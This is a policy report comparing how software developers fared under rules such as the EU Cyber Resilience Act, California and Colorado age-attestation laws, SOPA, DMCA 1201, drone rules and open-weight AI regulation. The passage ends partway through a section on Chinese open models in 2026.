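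The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, feared that it would have to certify software it gave away without any warranty. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which maintains the Python programming language, warned that it could become liable for products that other companies had built with Python, even though it had earned nothing from them. The same month Eclipse and about a dozen other groups complained in an open letter that the Commission had not properly consulted them. In July 2023 a parliamentary committee made one part of the problem worse. Its version of the Act treated regular donations from companies as a sign of commercial activity, which would have penalised projects for raising money for maintenance.

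The final text, in force since 10 December 2024, is much clearer. It exempts open-source software that its makers do not monetise, and company donations or contributions from paid employees are not enough to make the software commercial. People who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the act, and a site does not become a distributor just by hosting code.

The negotiators created a new legal role for foundations, the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use but does not sell the software itself. It must adopt a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, as far as it is involved in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but the authorities cannot fine it. Slater describes this as a lighter regime that distinguishes people by their actual role.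 This report classes open source here as *exempted*, although foundations still have a few duties.

Most of the responsibility falls on the company that builds an open-source component into a product it sells. The company must check the component, and if it finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written. This is sensible, since the company earns the money and knows how it uses the component. But the cheapest way to check a component may be to send its maintainer a questionnaire. A volunteer whose code is in hundreds of products could receive many of these, though they would be free to ignore them.

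Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about an attack and a fuller notice within 72 hours, even for products they sold before the act applied. The other main duties, including those of stewards, apply from 11 December 2027, so most of the work to date has been preparation. In 2024 seven foundations, including Apache, Eclipse, Python and Rust, began writing shared security specifications for their projects. But in a survey the Linux Foundation published in 2025, most respondents knew little or nothing about the act.

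### California's age signal

California's act, AB 1043, takes effect on 1 January 2027. When an adult sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of the device's main user. It then places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult. Each app's developer must request this bracket when the user downloads and opens the app. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, so the developer can no longer avoid child-protection rules by claiming ignorance.

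Biometric Update prefers the term "age attestation" to "verification" because nobody checks the stated age. Utah, Texas and Louisiana had already passed stricter laws that make app stores verify ages and obtain a parent's approval, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. Google and Meta supported California's milder version, and the Assembly gave it final approval 77–0.

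The act's definitions suited phones better than Linux distributions. *AB 1043* (GovBuddy, 2025) defines an operating system's provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" it, and an application's developer as anyone who "owns, maintains, or controls" it. But a Linux distribution contains thousands of programs written by different people and assembled by others. Its installer usually creates a username and password, but these stay on the computer, so its maintainers don't know who the users are. Read literally, the act would have required a volunteer who maintains a free text editor to write code requesting the user's age.

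The penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for negligence and $7,500 for an intentional violation. A distribution with 1,000 children among its Californian users could therefore have faced a penalty of $2.5 million for negligence. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and would probably not have pursued a hobby project, but few volunteers would want to rely on that. EFF (2026) pointed out in a letter of 11 May that such projects have little revenue and no lawyers, and that one of them, a small volunteer-made system called MidnightBSD, had already shut out all Californian users.

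EFF also called the act "fundamentally incompatible" with how people build open-source systems, which is a little overstated. Systemd, which most Linux distributions use to start up and manage the computer, gained a field for the user's birth date, and the larger distributions could probably have sent an age signal. Many of their contributors did not want to, and the smaller projects had nobody to do the work.

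### Colorado goes first

Colorado was considering a similar bill, SB26-051. System76, a Denver company, sells computers that run Pop!_OS, its own version of Linux. On 9 March 2026 its chief executive, Carl Richell, met Senator Matt Ball, one of the bill's authors. System76's principal engineer told Ubuntu developers that evening that Ball had suggested leaving out open source (Soller, 2026, *On the unfortunate need for an "age verification" API for legal compliance*). Richell hoped to move quickly enough to influence California, where legislators were about to amend their act.

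According to System76's *Colorado and California Exempt Open Source from Age Attestation*, Richell and others, including people at the Linux company Red Hat, then drafted wording, looked for holes in it and practised defending it. They exchanged drafts with lobbyists and volunteers in California. Richell testified at the bill's hearing on behalf of the "Open Source Community", as the Colorado General Assembly recorded. The amendment exempted open-source operating systems and apps, code repositories such as GitHub, and containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run (It's FOSS's *A Linux Hardware Maker is Convincing Colorado to Leave Open Source Alone*). Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 3 June, according to Colorado House Democrats' *ICYMI* (2026), and its duties begin on 1 January 2028 (Recording Law's *Colorado Signs Device-Level Age-Check Law (SB26-051)* (2026)).

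Richell mainly argued that open-source software does not profile children or show them targeted advertisements, so asking for their ages would reduce privacy without making anyone safer. This is a fair description of Pop!_OS but a less convincing reason for the exemption, because a child with a Linux laptop can open the same social networks as a child with any other laptop. The small number of children with Linux laptops probably did more to help the exemption pass.

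### AB 1856 and the licence test

California had already planned to amend its act for reasons unrelated to Linux. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1043 in October 2025, he asked the legislature to address complaints from streaming services and video game companies, whose customers often share a family account. Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, introduced AB 1856 in February 2026. CyberInsider (2026) connects the new bill with the concerns of Linux developers and EFF, but the committee reports collected by CalMatters (2026) describe it as a response to the governor's request. In April the bill still did little for open source, since it applied the duty to operating systems with an account setup feature, which most Linux distributions have.

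The real exemption came with amendments on 18 May, a week after EFF's letter. The bill no longer counts people as operating system providers if they distribute a system or app under a licence that lets others "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), also excludes software components not offered to consumers as separate apps. It now defines a developer as someone who owns an app, or who maintains or controls its hosting in an app store, so a volunteer who only helps maintain the code no longer qualifies.

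The Assembly passed the bill 68 to 1 on 26 May. The Senate passed it 40 to 0 on 26 August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the next day, 69 to 0. (Some reports give the Senate vote as 39 to 0, as the legislature first logged it, but the roll call lists 40 names.) Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

The best-known open-source organisations spoke up late. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Organizations Weigh in on Age Attestation* (2026), which the FreeBSD Foundation and two other groups also signed, is dated 27 May. Colorado's legislature had already finished with its bill and California's Assembly had voted the day before, so the statement was useful mainly to other states. It warned that age rules could become so complicated that only large vendors could offer an operating system.

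### How far the exemption reaches

The exemption applies to a "person or entity" that distributes open-source software, without requiring that software to be the device's operating system. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) notes that Microsoft and Google could try to claim the exemption, since both give away a good deal of open-source software. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would exempt the companies the act was written to regulate. Android is a harder case because Google publishes the core of the system under an open licence, but most phones come with closed software on top. CyberInsider raises the same doubt about SteamOS, the Linux-based system on Valve's handheld game consoles.

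EFF asked in May what would happen when a company builds an open-source system into a commercial product, and the question remains unresolved in the final text. It matters to System76, which sells such a product, but Richell has still announced that Pop!_OS will contain no age checks.

The wording also does not exempt some open-source programmers, because it changes who is an operating system provider but has no equivalent clause for app developers or app stores. A volunteer who owns a free app in Apple's App Store therefore still seems to be required to request each user's age bracket and to face the same penalties as a large company. Colorado's amendment was more careful and named apps and code repositories.

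### The extension to browsers and websites

The version in which the Assembly exempted Linux would also have extended the age signal to the web, by requiring browsers to request the user's age bracket from the operating system and pass it on to websites. EFF called the exemption "a definite win" but still opposed the bill, saying it would make all browsers and websites collect ages. EFF was right about browsers but exaggerated the effect on websites. As a Senate committee's report explained, the duty covered only sites that another law already required to verify ages. The open-source exemption would not have helped the makers of Firefox, because it covered only operating system providers.

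Two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, had also objected to the extension. They argued that app stores give companies a central place to pass on an age signal reliably, and that the web has no equivalent. The Senate's amendments of 1 July removed the duties on browsers and websites, and two weeks later EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856. Industry and EFF wanted the same deletion, so it is hard to know which persuaded the legislature.

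A smaller duty remains. Linuxiac's *California's Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* explains that a developer who receives an age signal through an app must also treat it as true when the same user logs in to the developer's own website. This was not an expansion, because AB 1043 had already applied the signal to every way of reaching an app.

### Why the exemption was easy to win

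Supporters of age checks gave up almost nothing by exempting Linux. They wanted to reach children on phones, tablets and ordinary family computers, and Apple, Google and Microsoft supply the operating systems for nearly all of those. Children Now and Common Sense Media, two children's advocacy groups, still supported AB 1856 in late August, three months after the exemption was added. The film studios and trade groups that opposed the bill did so for other reasons. The bill was also already moving through the legislature because of the streaming services, so the programmers did not need to find a sponsor or get their own bill passed.

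Europe could not ignore open source in the same way, because 98% of codebases contain some, according to the Open Source Initiative's statement. A security law that skipped it would have left flaws in nearly every product. The negotiators made the company selling the product responsible for those flaws, after two years of argument about who counts as commercial. California needed about three months from the first meeting in Colorado. The EU had already excluded code-sharing sites from its upload rules in 2019, and it also put an open-source exemption in its AI Act.

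The Cyber Resilience Act's exemption depends on what a supplier does with the software, so Red Hat, which sells subscriptions to its version of Linux, has a manufacturer's duties. California's exemption depends on the licence, and Red Hat appears to qualify. A licence is much easier to check, but it is little indication of whether a supplier could carry out the duty. Slater thinks that obligations should depend on a person's actual knowledge and control, and that software should not escape regulation merely because it is open. By that standard Europe's test is better, because California's would exempt a large company with millions of registered users as long as it used the right licence.

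### Everyone who does not use Linux

Neither exemption reduces the burden on anyone else. From January, people who set up a new Windows computer or iPhone in California will have to state the main user's age under AB 1043, which EFF still considers unconstitutional. EFF argues that the threat of penalties will push companies to demand identity documents or face scans instead of just asking for an age, which would make it harder for adults to stay anonymous too. The Linux exemption does nothing about this, and it removed a group of unusually capable opponents from the dispute. On the day he signed AB 1856, Newsom also signed AB 1709, another bill EFF had opposed. *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans* (Liu and Alajaji, 2026) describes AB 1709 as in practice a ban on social media for people under 16.

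Programmers have exemptions only where somebody negotiated them. Richell hopes other legislatures will copy the wording from Colorado and California, but they don't have to, and similar proposals are spreading in the United States and abroad. System76 had a sympathetic senator in its home state and a chief executive who could work on the issue for months. A volunteer project elsewhere may learn about a bill only after it has passed.

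## What determined the outcomes

The table compares the thirteen results from disputes over encryption, copyright, patents, hacking tools, firmware and age checks that are far enough along to compare. Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive has two rows because code hosts escaped it and video platforms did not. The printer laws also have two because the outcomes in New York and California differed. The table omits Europe's radio rule because the European Commission has not yet decided what to do with it. "Intended" means a rule's sponsors wanted to restrict the code or service in question, and "accidental" means they were aiming at something else.

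| Rule and aim | Effect on developers | Their corporate allies | Organised opponents (supporters of the rule) | Deciding body | Outcome at the time | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key escrow, 1993–97: police access to messages | Intended | Most of the computer industry | NSA, police | Clinton administration | Defeated | No US escrow law; other governments still seek access |
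| Encryption export controls, 1991–2000: protect foreign intelligence | Intended | Software industry | NSA | White House, pressed by Congress and courts | Exempted for published code; rewritten for products | Exception survives |
| DMCA section 1201, 1998: protect digital locks | Intended | Few | Film and record companies | Congress, then courts | Upheld | Upheld, with more temporary exemptions |
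| EU software patent directive, 2002–05: uniform patent rules | Intended | Small software firms; large electronics firms at the last vote | Large electronics firms until the last vote | European Parliament | Defeated | Patent office still grants software patents |
| Article 17, code hosts, 2016–19: make sites license uploads | Accidental | GitHub | None on this point | European Parliament and Council | Exempted | Exemption stands |
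| Article 17, other platforms, 2016–19: same aim | Intended | Google | Record companies | European Parliament and Council | Upheld | Upheld in court, with safeguards |
| SOPA and PIPA, 2011–12: block foreign pirate sites | Intended in one clause | Google, Facebook and others | Film and record companies | Congress | Defeated | New blocking bills pending |
| Export control on hacking tools, 2013–21: limit spyware sales | Accidental | Google, Microsoft, security firms | Human rights groups | 41 governments, then the Commerce Department | Rewritten | In force as rewritten |
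| FCC router rules, 2014–16: prevent radio interference | Accidental | Few | None outside the FCC | FCC | Guidance rewritten | Manufacturers decide what to lock |
| New York printer law, 2026: stop gun printing | Intended | Adafruit | Supporters of gun control | State legislature | Upheld | Standards not yet written |
| California printer law, 2026: same aim | Intended | Few | Everytown | State legislature | Rewritten | Ban depends on a future standard |
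| Cyber Resilience Act, 2022–24: secure products | Accidental | Foundations with company members | None on this point | EU institutions | Exempted | Main duties start in December 2027 |
| California age signal, 2025–26: protect children online | Accidental | System76, people at Red Hat | None on this point | State legislature | Exempted | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The table's thirteen rows are too few for statistics, and most are included because they became famous. A bill that passed because no programmer read it would not have become famous, so the table probably makes developers look more successful than they are. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) avoided this problem by choosing its issues at random (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*). It followed 98 issues in Washington over four years.

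The cases also influence one another, since EFF fought in most of the American ones. Possible causes also occur together. In January 2012, SOPA's opponents had engineers' evidence, Google, a Senate hold and the Wikipedia blackout, and we can't test what would have happened without one of them. But a single counterexample shows that a condition is not necessary, so the cases are better for ruling out explanations than for proving them.

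### Accidental and intended harm

The outcomes differ most by whether a rule was meant to affect developers. All five rules that affected them by accident ended in an exemption or a rewrite. Of the eight that were meant to affect them, three were defeated, three were upheld, one ended in an exemption and one was rewritten.

Article 17 is the best case because it allows a comparison within a single law. In the same vote, MEPs excluded GitHub from its rules and kept YouTube under them. Both sites belonged to giant companies (Microsoft owned GitHub by then), and the street protests were about YouTube, so neither money nor protest explains the difference. The encryption export controls are the counterexample, because they deliberately targeted code but still made an exception for published source code.

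This reasoning could be circular, because any rule looks accidental once its sponsors have backed down. Officials said they had never meant the export control on hacking tools to cover exploits, yet the American draft would have refused licences for zero-day exploits by default, which suggests the coverage was deliberate. The Cyber Resilience Act is a safer example of accidental coverage, since the Commission's first draft already tried to exclude hobbyists. If the control on hacking tools is counted as deliberate instead, the pattern still holds among the remaining four cases.

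The outcomes may be better explained by what the sponsors would have lost by giving way. Children's groups lost almost nothing when California exempted Linux. The NSA kept its controls on sales to foreign governments when it gave up on published source code, so the export controls fit this explanation too. An exemption for open printer firmware would have defeated the purpose of the gun-printing laws, and neither state granted one. Developers seem to win an exemption only when it leaves the sponsors' main aim intact. Defeating a proposal did not require this, because the sponsors of SOPA and key escrow lost nearly everything they had asked for.

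### Corporate allies and Olson's problem

In *collective action* (2008), the economist Mancur Olson summarizes a theory he first published in 1965 of why large groups often fail to defend an interest that all their members share. A successful campaign benefits even the members who did nothing, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Someone who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million.

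Suppose stopping a rule is worth $1 million to a group, split equally among its members, and the campaign costs $50,000. In a group of ten companies, each gains $100,000 and could sensibly pay for the whole campaign itself, but in a group of a million hobbyists, each gains only $1 and has no financial reason to do the same.

A few film studios and record companies each had much to gain from section 1201 of the DMCA, while the harm fell on many people who wanted to play a disc or repair a tractor. The Save WiFi campaign's failure to raise money fits the same pattern.

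Olson saw two ways to overcome free riding. A group can offer what he calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes, such as a union's control over who gets hired. Social pressure can have the same effect in small groups, and in large ones made up of many small groups, which is roughly how open-source projects are organised. The second way is for one member to want the result enough to contribute regardless of what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* extends this point to a small subgroup that would gain even if only its own members contributed.

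Microsoft paid for much of the lobbying against key escrow, and PGP's users benefited without paying. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". But a group's large member funds only as much of the common good as it wants for itself. The software companies of the 1990s mainly wanted to sell finished products, so a volunteer who needed more than that had to get it another way, as Bernstein did in court.

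Developers did not need large companies as allies to win a small change, since the FCC dropped its reference to DD-WRT when hardly any large company had asked it to. Nor did such allies guarantee success, as Google fought Article 13 and lost. But no rule in the table was defeated while large companies were united behind it. Large companies opposed both key escrow and SOPA, and the electronics firms had turned against the patent directive by the day of the vote.

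Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. According to Pfaff and colleagues, this was because most issues had rich and poor groups on both sides. Good Authority, in an article about the same research, reports that business and citizen groups did equally well "in a fair fight". That result doesn't apply to a volunteer project facing an industry alone, because the two sides are not evenly matched.

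### ACTA and the uses of protest

The defeat of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) shows that opponents do not always need a large corporate ally, even to defeat a measure. ACTA was a treaty to tighten the enforcement of copyrights, patents and trademarks, and 31 countries and the EU signed it in 2011 and 2012. Business associations, including those of the music and film industries, supported it, while most of its opponents were citizen groups with little money. On 4 July 2012 the European Parliament refused its consent by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

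Dür and Mateo (2014) argue that a few citizen groups drew public attention to the treaty, which encouraged more groups to join and eventually led politicians to decide against ratifying it. *Interest Group Influence in International Governance*, their earlier paper based on 80 interviews with groups on both sides, argues that the campaign forced businesses to make their case in public, which they were badly prepared to do because they were used to explaining things to officials in meetings.

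*The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU* puts more weight on allies inside the Parliament. The FFII and other digital rights groups had been working with Green MEPs since early 2010. They were disheartened by the end of 2011, after the Parliament had passed a resolution in favour of ACTA in November 2010. Days after the SOPA blackout, protests broke out in Central and Eastern Europe. Between 10,000 and 20,000 people marched in Warsaw, and the Polish prime minister said Poland would not ratify ACTA.

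The marchers had no connection with the groups in Brussels, but those groups knew how to use the marches. The groups that MEPs regarded as experts lobbied receptive conservatives, while the grass-roots groups lobbied undecided Social Democrats and Liberals. The Parliament had also recently gained the power to veto trade treaties and was keen to use it.

This account rests on 18 interviews, mostly with MEPs, assistants and activists who took part in the opposition and would tend to think their own contacts mattered. The timing only partly supports them. Two years of inside work had not produced a majority. The street protests were the new factor and produced one within months, though they might have faded without the inside work.

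In *Lobbying and Lawmaking in the European Union*, Farrand (2015) concludes from ACTA and three earlier copyright laws that, in general, industry gets its way when voters are not paying attention and struggles when they are. The 2019 vote on upload filters does not fit this rule well, because the Parliament passed that directive despite mass protests.

The difference probably lies in the question that MEPs had to answer.

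ACTA reached the European Parliament as a finished treaty that members could only accept or reject, and rejecting it left existing law unchanged. Rejecting the 2019 copyright directive would also have meant losing its popular parts. Mass protest therefore helps most when politicians face a single yes-or-no vote and lose little by voting no. Both conditions held for SOPA, the most successful case of mass protest in the table.

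None of the exemptions for open source depended on a large crowd. Politicians can learn from a march how many voters dislike a bill and how strongly they feel, but it takes someone who knows both the technology and the legal text to show an official which definition of "intrusion software" would not cover bug reports.

### Why agencies ignore form letters

Research on American agencies points the same way. *Lost in the flood* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,049 campaigns in which organisations had their supporters send identical or near-identical comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency cited these comments less often than others, and its final rules rarely matched their requests. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) suggests this is likely because comments from individuals tend to contain little new information. Expert comments don't guarantee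 success either, as the 2022 study found that the agency's rules generally did not adopt changes requested in comments from outside these campaigns.

*Policy Influence* criticises this kind of comparison because the same organisation may send both a lawyer's detailed comment and 10,000 form letters meant to give that comment political weight. The study therefore examines whether whole coalitions got what they wanted. It still finds little evidence that public pressure helps directly. Pressure does make members of Congress more likely to get involved, and coalitions with more legislators supporting them do better, but legislators side disproportionately with coalitions led by business.

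In the campaign against the export control on hacking tools, Google and Microsoft made the same complaints as independent researchers, and members of Congress took them up.

### Evidence and ready-made wording

Technical evidence appears in nearly every row, including the ones that developers lost, so its presence explains little by itself. The kind of evidence mattered more. Engineers did best when they showed that a rule would damage something its sponsors valued. Blocking domain names would have undermined DNSSEC, and requiring licenses for exploits would have delayed the repair of security flaws. The DNS argument is the strongest example, because SOPA's sponsors were already retreating on domain blocking before the blackout.

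Evidence that people will get around a rule has been much less effective. Judge Kaplan banned DeCSS and New York passed its printer law despite such evidence, although it probably helped make both printer laws depend on whether blocking is feasible.

Ready-made wording helps because lawmakers are short of time and expertise. Farrand quotes a European Parliament adviser who said of interest groups' suggestions that "sometimes it is very tempting to copy and paste their amendments". The best example is Colorado's exemption, which System76 and its allies drafted. Every exemption needs workable text, but developers do not have to write it. The FCC ignored the alternative rule from Dave Täht and Vint Cerf and fixed its guidance in its own words.

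Narrowing a measure that has become unpopular will not necessarily save it. According to *Enforcement vs. access*, early drafts of ACTA covered all online infringement, while the final version covered only commercial activity. The European Parliament still rejected it.

### Stopping a bill and changing a law

None of the three measures that developers defeated had become law. Congress never enacted key escrow or SOPA, and the European Parliament rejected the patent directive at its second reading. The closest thing to a necessary condition for a defeat seems to be that the measure is not yet law. ACTA also meets this condition, because the EU had signed it but not ratified it.

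It also fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found in Washington, where 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Defenders of existing policy often need to do very little, and a Cato Institute review of their book adds that they do well by arguing that change will have uncertain results. The engineers made a similar argument about PIPA.

A bill can fail at many points, which helps whichever side prefers the existing law. Developers benefited most from this in the fight over SOPA, where Senator Wyden's holds delayed the legislation. But once section 1201 of the DMCA was in force, the same obstacles protected it, and Zoe Lofgren's bill to legalise circumvention for lawful purposes made no progress. The encryption export controls are the only long-standing restriction in the table that developers substantially removed, and doing so took most of a decade and the support of a large industry.

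Legislators can also avoid these obstacles by attaching a rule to a bill that has to pass. New York put its printer law in the state budget. Congress used an annual defence act against drone hobbyists. The drone dispute is from outside software, which makes it a useful check on the other explanations.

### The drone hobbyists' victory in court

In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" flown by hobbyists within certain safety limits. Three years later the FAA required owners of small recreational drones to register. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in the D.C. Circuit's *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017), Judge Kavanaugh held that the registration rule violated the 2012 act. He also noted that Congress was "always free to repeal or amend" the ban, Courthouse News reported.

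Congress restored the registration rule before the end of the year, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018). Taylor lost this second case. In 2018 Congress narrowed the hobbyists' exemption itself. The FAA then proposed remote identification, which makes a drone broadcast its serial number, its position and the position of its controls to anyone nearby with a suitable phone.

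The FAA received about 53,000 comments on its proposed rule. The *Final Rule on Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft (Part 89)* (2020) kept the requirement that drones broadcast identification data, but dropped the requirement to send it over the internet as well. It also let owners add a broadcast module to an old drone, and allowed schools as well as flying clubs to apply for areas where drones without the equipment could fly.

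Tyler Brennan, who owned a racing drone shop, argued that this was surveillance without a warrant. Judge Pillard rejected the claim in the D.C. Circuit's *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022) because people nearly always fly drones in public. Vacek objects in *Case Comment* that the court never settled how far the FAA's authority extends into the air just above private land. AUVSI, the drone industry's association, had filed a brief supporting the FAA, since companies that want to deliver parcels by drone need regulators to trust the technology.

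The hobbyists won a clear court victory, which the programmers never quite did, but it lasted less than a year. Congress could change the statute that the hobbyists' case rested on, but not the First Amendment, which was the basis of Bernstein's case. That may be why the White House settled with the programmers while Congress overruled the hobbyists. The hobbyists also lacked a large corporate ally, which probably mattered too. The best evidence in the table that court rulings help is the exception for published encryption code. The counterexamples are *Corley* and *Green*, in which judges agreed that code is speech but upheld the law. Rulings can help, mainly as a threat, but no court in the table permanently struck down a rule.

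Non-compliance is the weakest explanation. It can make a rule matter less, but it doesn't explain the decision to change a rule in any of the thirteen cases. Its strongest support comes from the California trade-secret dispute over DeCSS, where wide copying helped the defendant. However, people have openly broken section 1201 for more than 25 years without getting it repealed.

Noncompliance delayed enforcement of the remote identification rule for drones. In August 2023, just before the deadline, 328,372 recreational flyers still had no remote identification, according to the FAA. Many lacked it because the modules were expensive and hard to find, not because they were protesting. The agency held off on penalties for six months, and the FAA (2024) then announced that from 16 March anyone who flew without the equipment could face a fine or lose their pilot certificate. The rule also requires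 manufacturers to build most new drones so that the owner cannot switch off the identification broadcast and the drone will not take off if the broadcast fails. Refusing to comply therefore gets harder as the old drones wear out.

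## The disputes over open AI weights, 2023–2026

In 2023 some companies that built the most advanced AI models asked for regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models, while European legislators hurried to rewrite their AI Act and governments held their first summit on AI safety. Licensing would have been a particular problem for anyone who published weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are downloaded, and a regulator would therefore have a good reason to refuse permission at the start. Three years later OpenAI signed a letter against restricting open weights, and most of the pressure for restrictions concerned models from China.

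### Europe's exemption and its limit

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, would mostly have regulated particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which can write, translate and program. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face (the main site where people share open models) and several non-profit groups published a joint paper asking legislators to keep those duties light for open-source developers. Two of the groups, EleutherAI and LAION, had begun as volunteer projects. That November the French, German and Italian governments went further, opposing binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral.

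The final act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the documentation duties, but not the others, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information about its design and use.

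The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if the weights are public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. (Meta's licence also restricts some uses, so the model would probably have failed the open-source test anyway.)

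A developer cannot do all of this for a model it no longer controls. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the act's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that open weights are hard to monitor after release. The code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

Open source was exempted, but only up to a limit on the size of the training run. The limit hardly affected volunteers, who could not afford a run that large. It mattered to Meta and to any European company that hoped to catch up, and three governments tried and failed to remove it.

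### The NTIA consultation

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The department's NTIA asked for public comments the following February. GitHub's *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* summarises the company's reply. GitHub argued that governments should regulate complete AI systems and how people use them, because restricting a model would probably inhibit useful work more than it would prevent crime. It also said the evidence did not support restrictions on sharing models.

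The NTIA's report of July 2024 agreed about the evidence but drew a weaker conclusion. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep testing models and watching for signs of danger, and to be ready to act on them. Commenters had urged the agency to consider marginal, or added, risk, and that test can give a different result for each new model.

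### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its later versions covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. If someone used the model to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, the state could have sued a developer that had neglected its duties.

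No developer could do this for published weights or control how others retrained them, yet the bill made the original developer partly responsible for modified versions. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI sent joint comments raising concerns about openness. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

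Wiener made two concessions to open source. In June he limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled. In August he made clear that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning another developer's model would not count as its developer. This protected practically every hobbyist and university laboratory, but companies that published weights, such as Meta, remained responsible for what others did with cheaply modified copies, and the large companies went on opposing the bill.

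The legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, though a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. That objection applies to closed models too. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing that leading laboratories release small versions of their models for research, attributes the bill's defeat to criticism about innovation. This is probably right but incomplete, because majorities in both houses had heard the same criticism and voted yes. The bill failed because one official, the governor, was unconvinced, and companies had far better access to him than volunteers did.

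The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety plans, which companies that release weights can do as easily as those that do not.

### The export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's short-lived export rule for the most advanced closed models exempted published weights because officials judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since controlling it would achieve little if foreigners could download something better. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule covered.

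Volunteers did not campaign for this exemption beforehand, because the administration issued the rule without first publishing a draft. The NTIA's report from six months earlier probably helped, and US export law already exempted published technology, as security researchers had found with hacking tools. Nvidia and other companies attacked the rule's limits on chips, which did not concern weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule and then, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, encouraged American companies to release open models.

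### The blacklist that nobody used

Chinese companies were by then releasing many of the strongest open models. In June 2025, members of Congress from both parties proposed barring Chinese AI from federal agencies, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. A narrower version became law in the annual defence act. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* describes a ban on certain AI that covers DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and High Flyer, the investment company behind it.

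Officials also prepared a wider measure. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a committee of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List in 2025. Developers played no part in the administration's later decision to hold back, which it made to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

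Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List probably would not have kept its models out of the United States. The list, a trade blacklist to which the Commerce Department added NSO in 2021, restricts sales to a company. It does not clearly forbid Americans to download files the company has released publicly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that a listing would have kept the models out. But the Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the list, and in November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) complained that anyone could still get the weights of Zhipu's newest model. A listing might still worry company lawyers, and it would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American chips for its next model.

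### Kimi K3 and the options of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, introduced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. American models were still more powerful, but CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that many companies preferred the cheaper Chinese ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which means using its answers to train K3.

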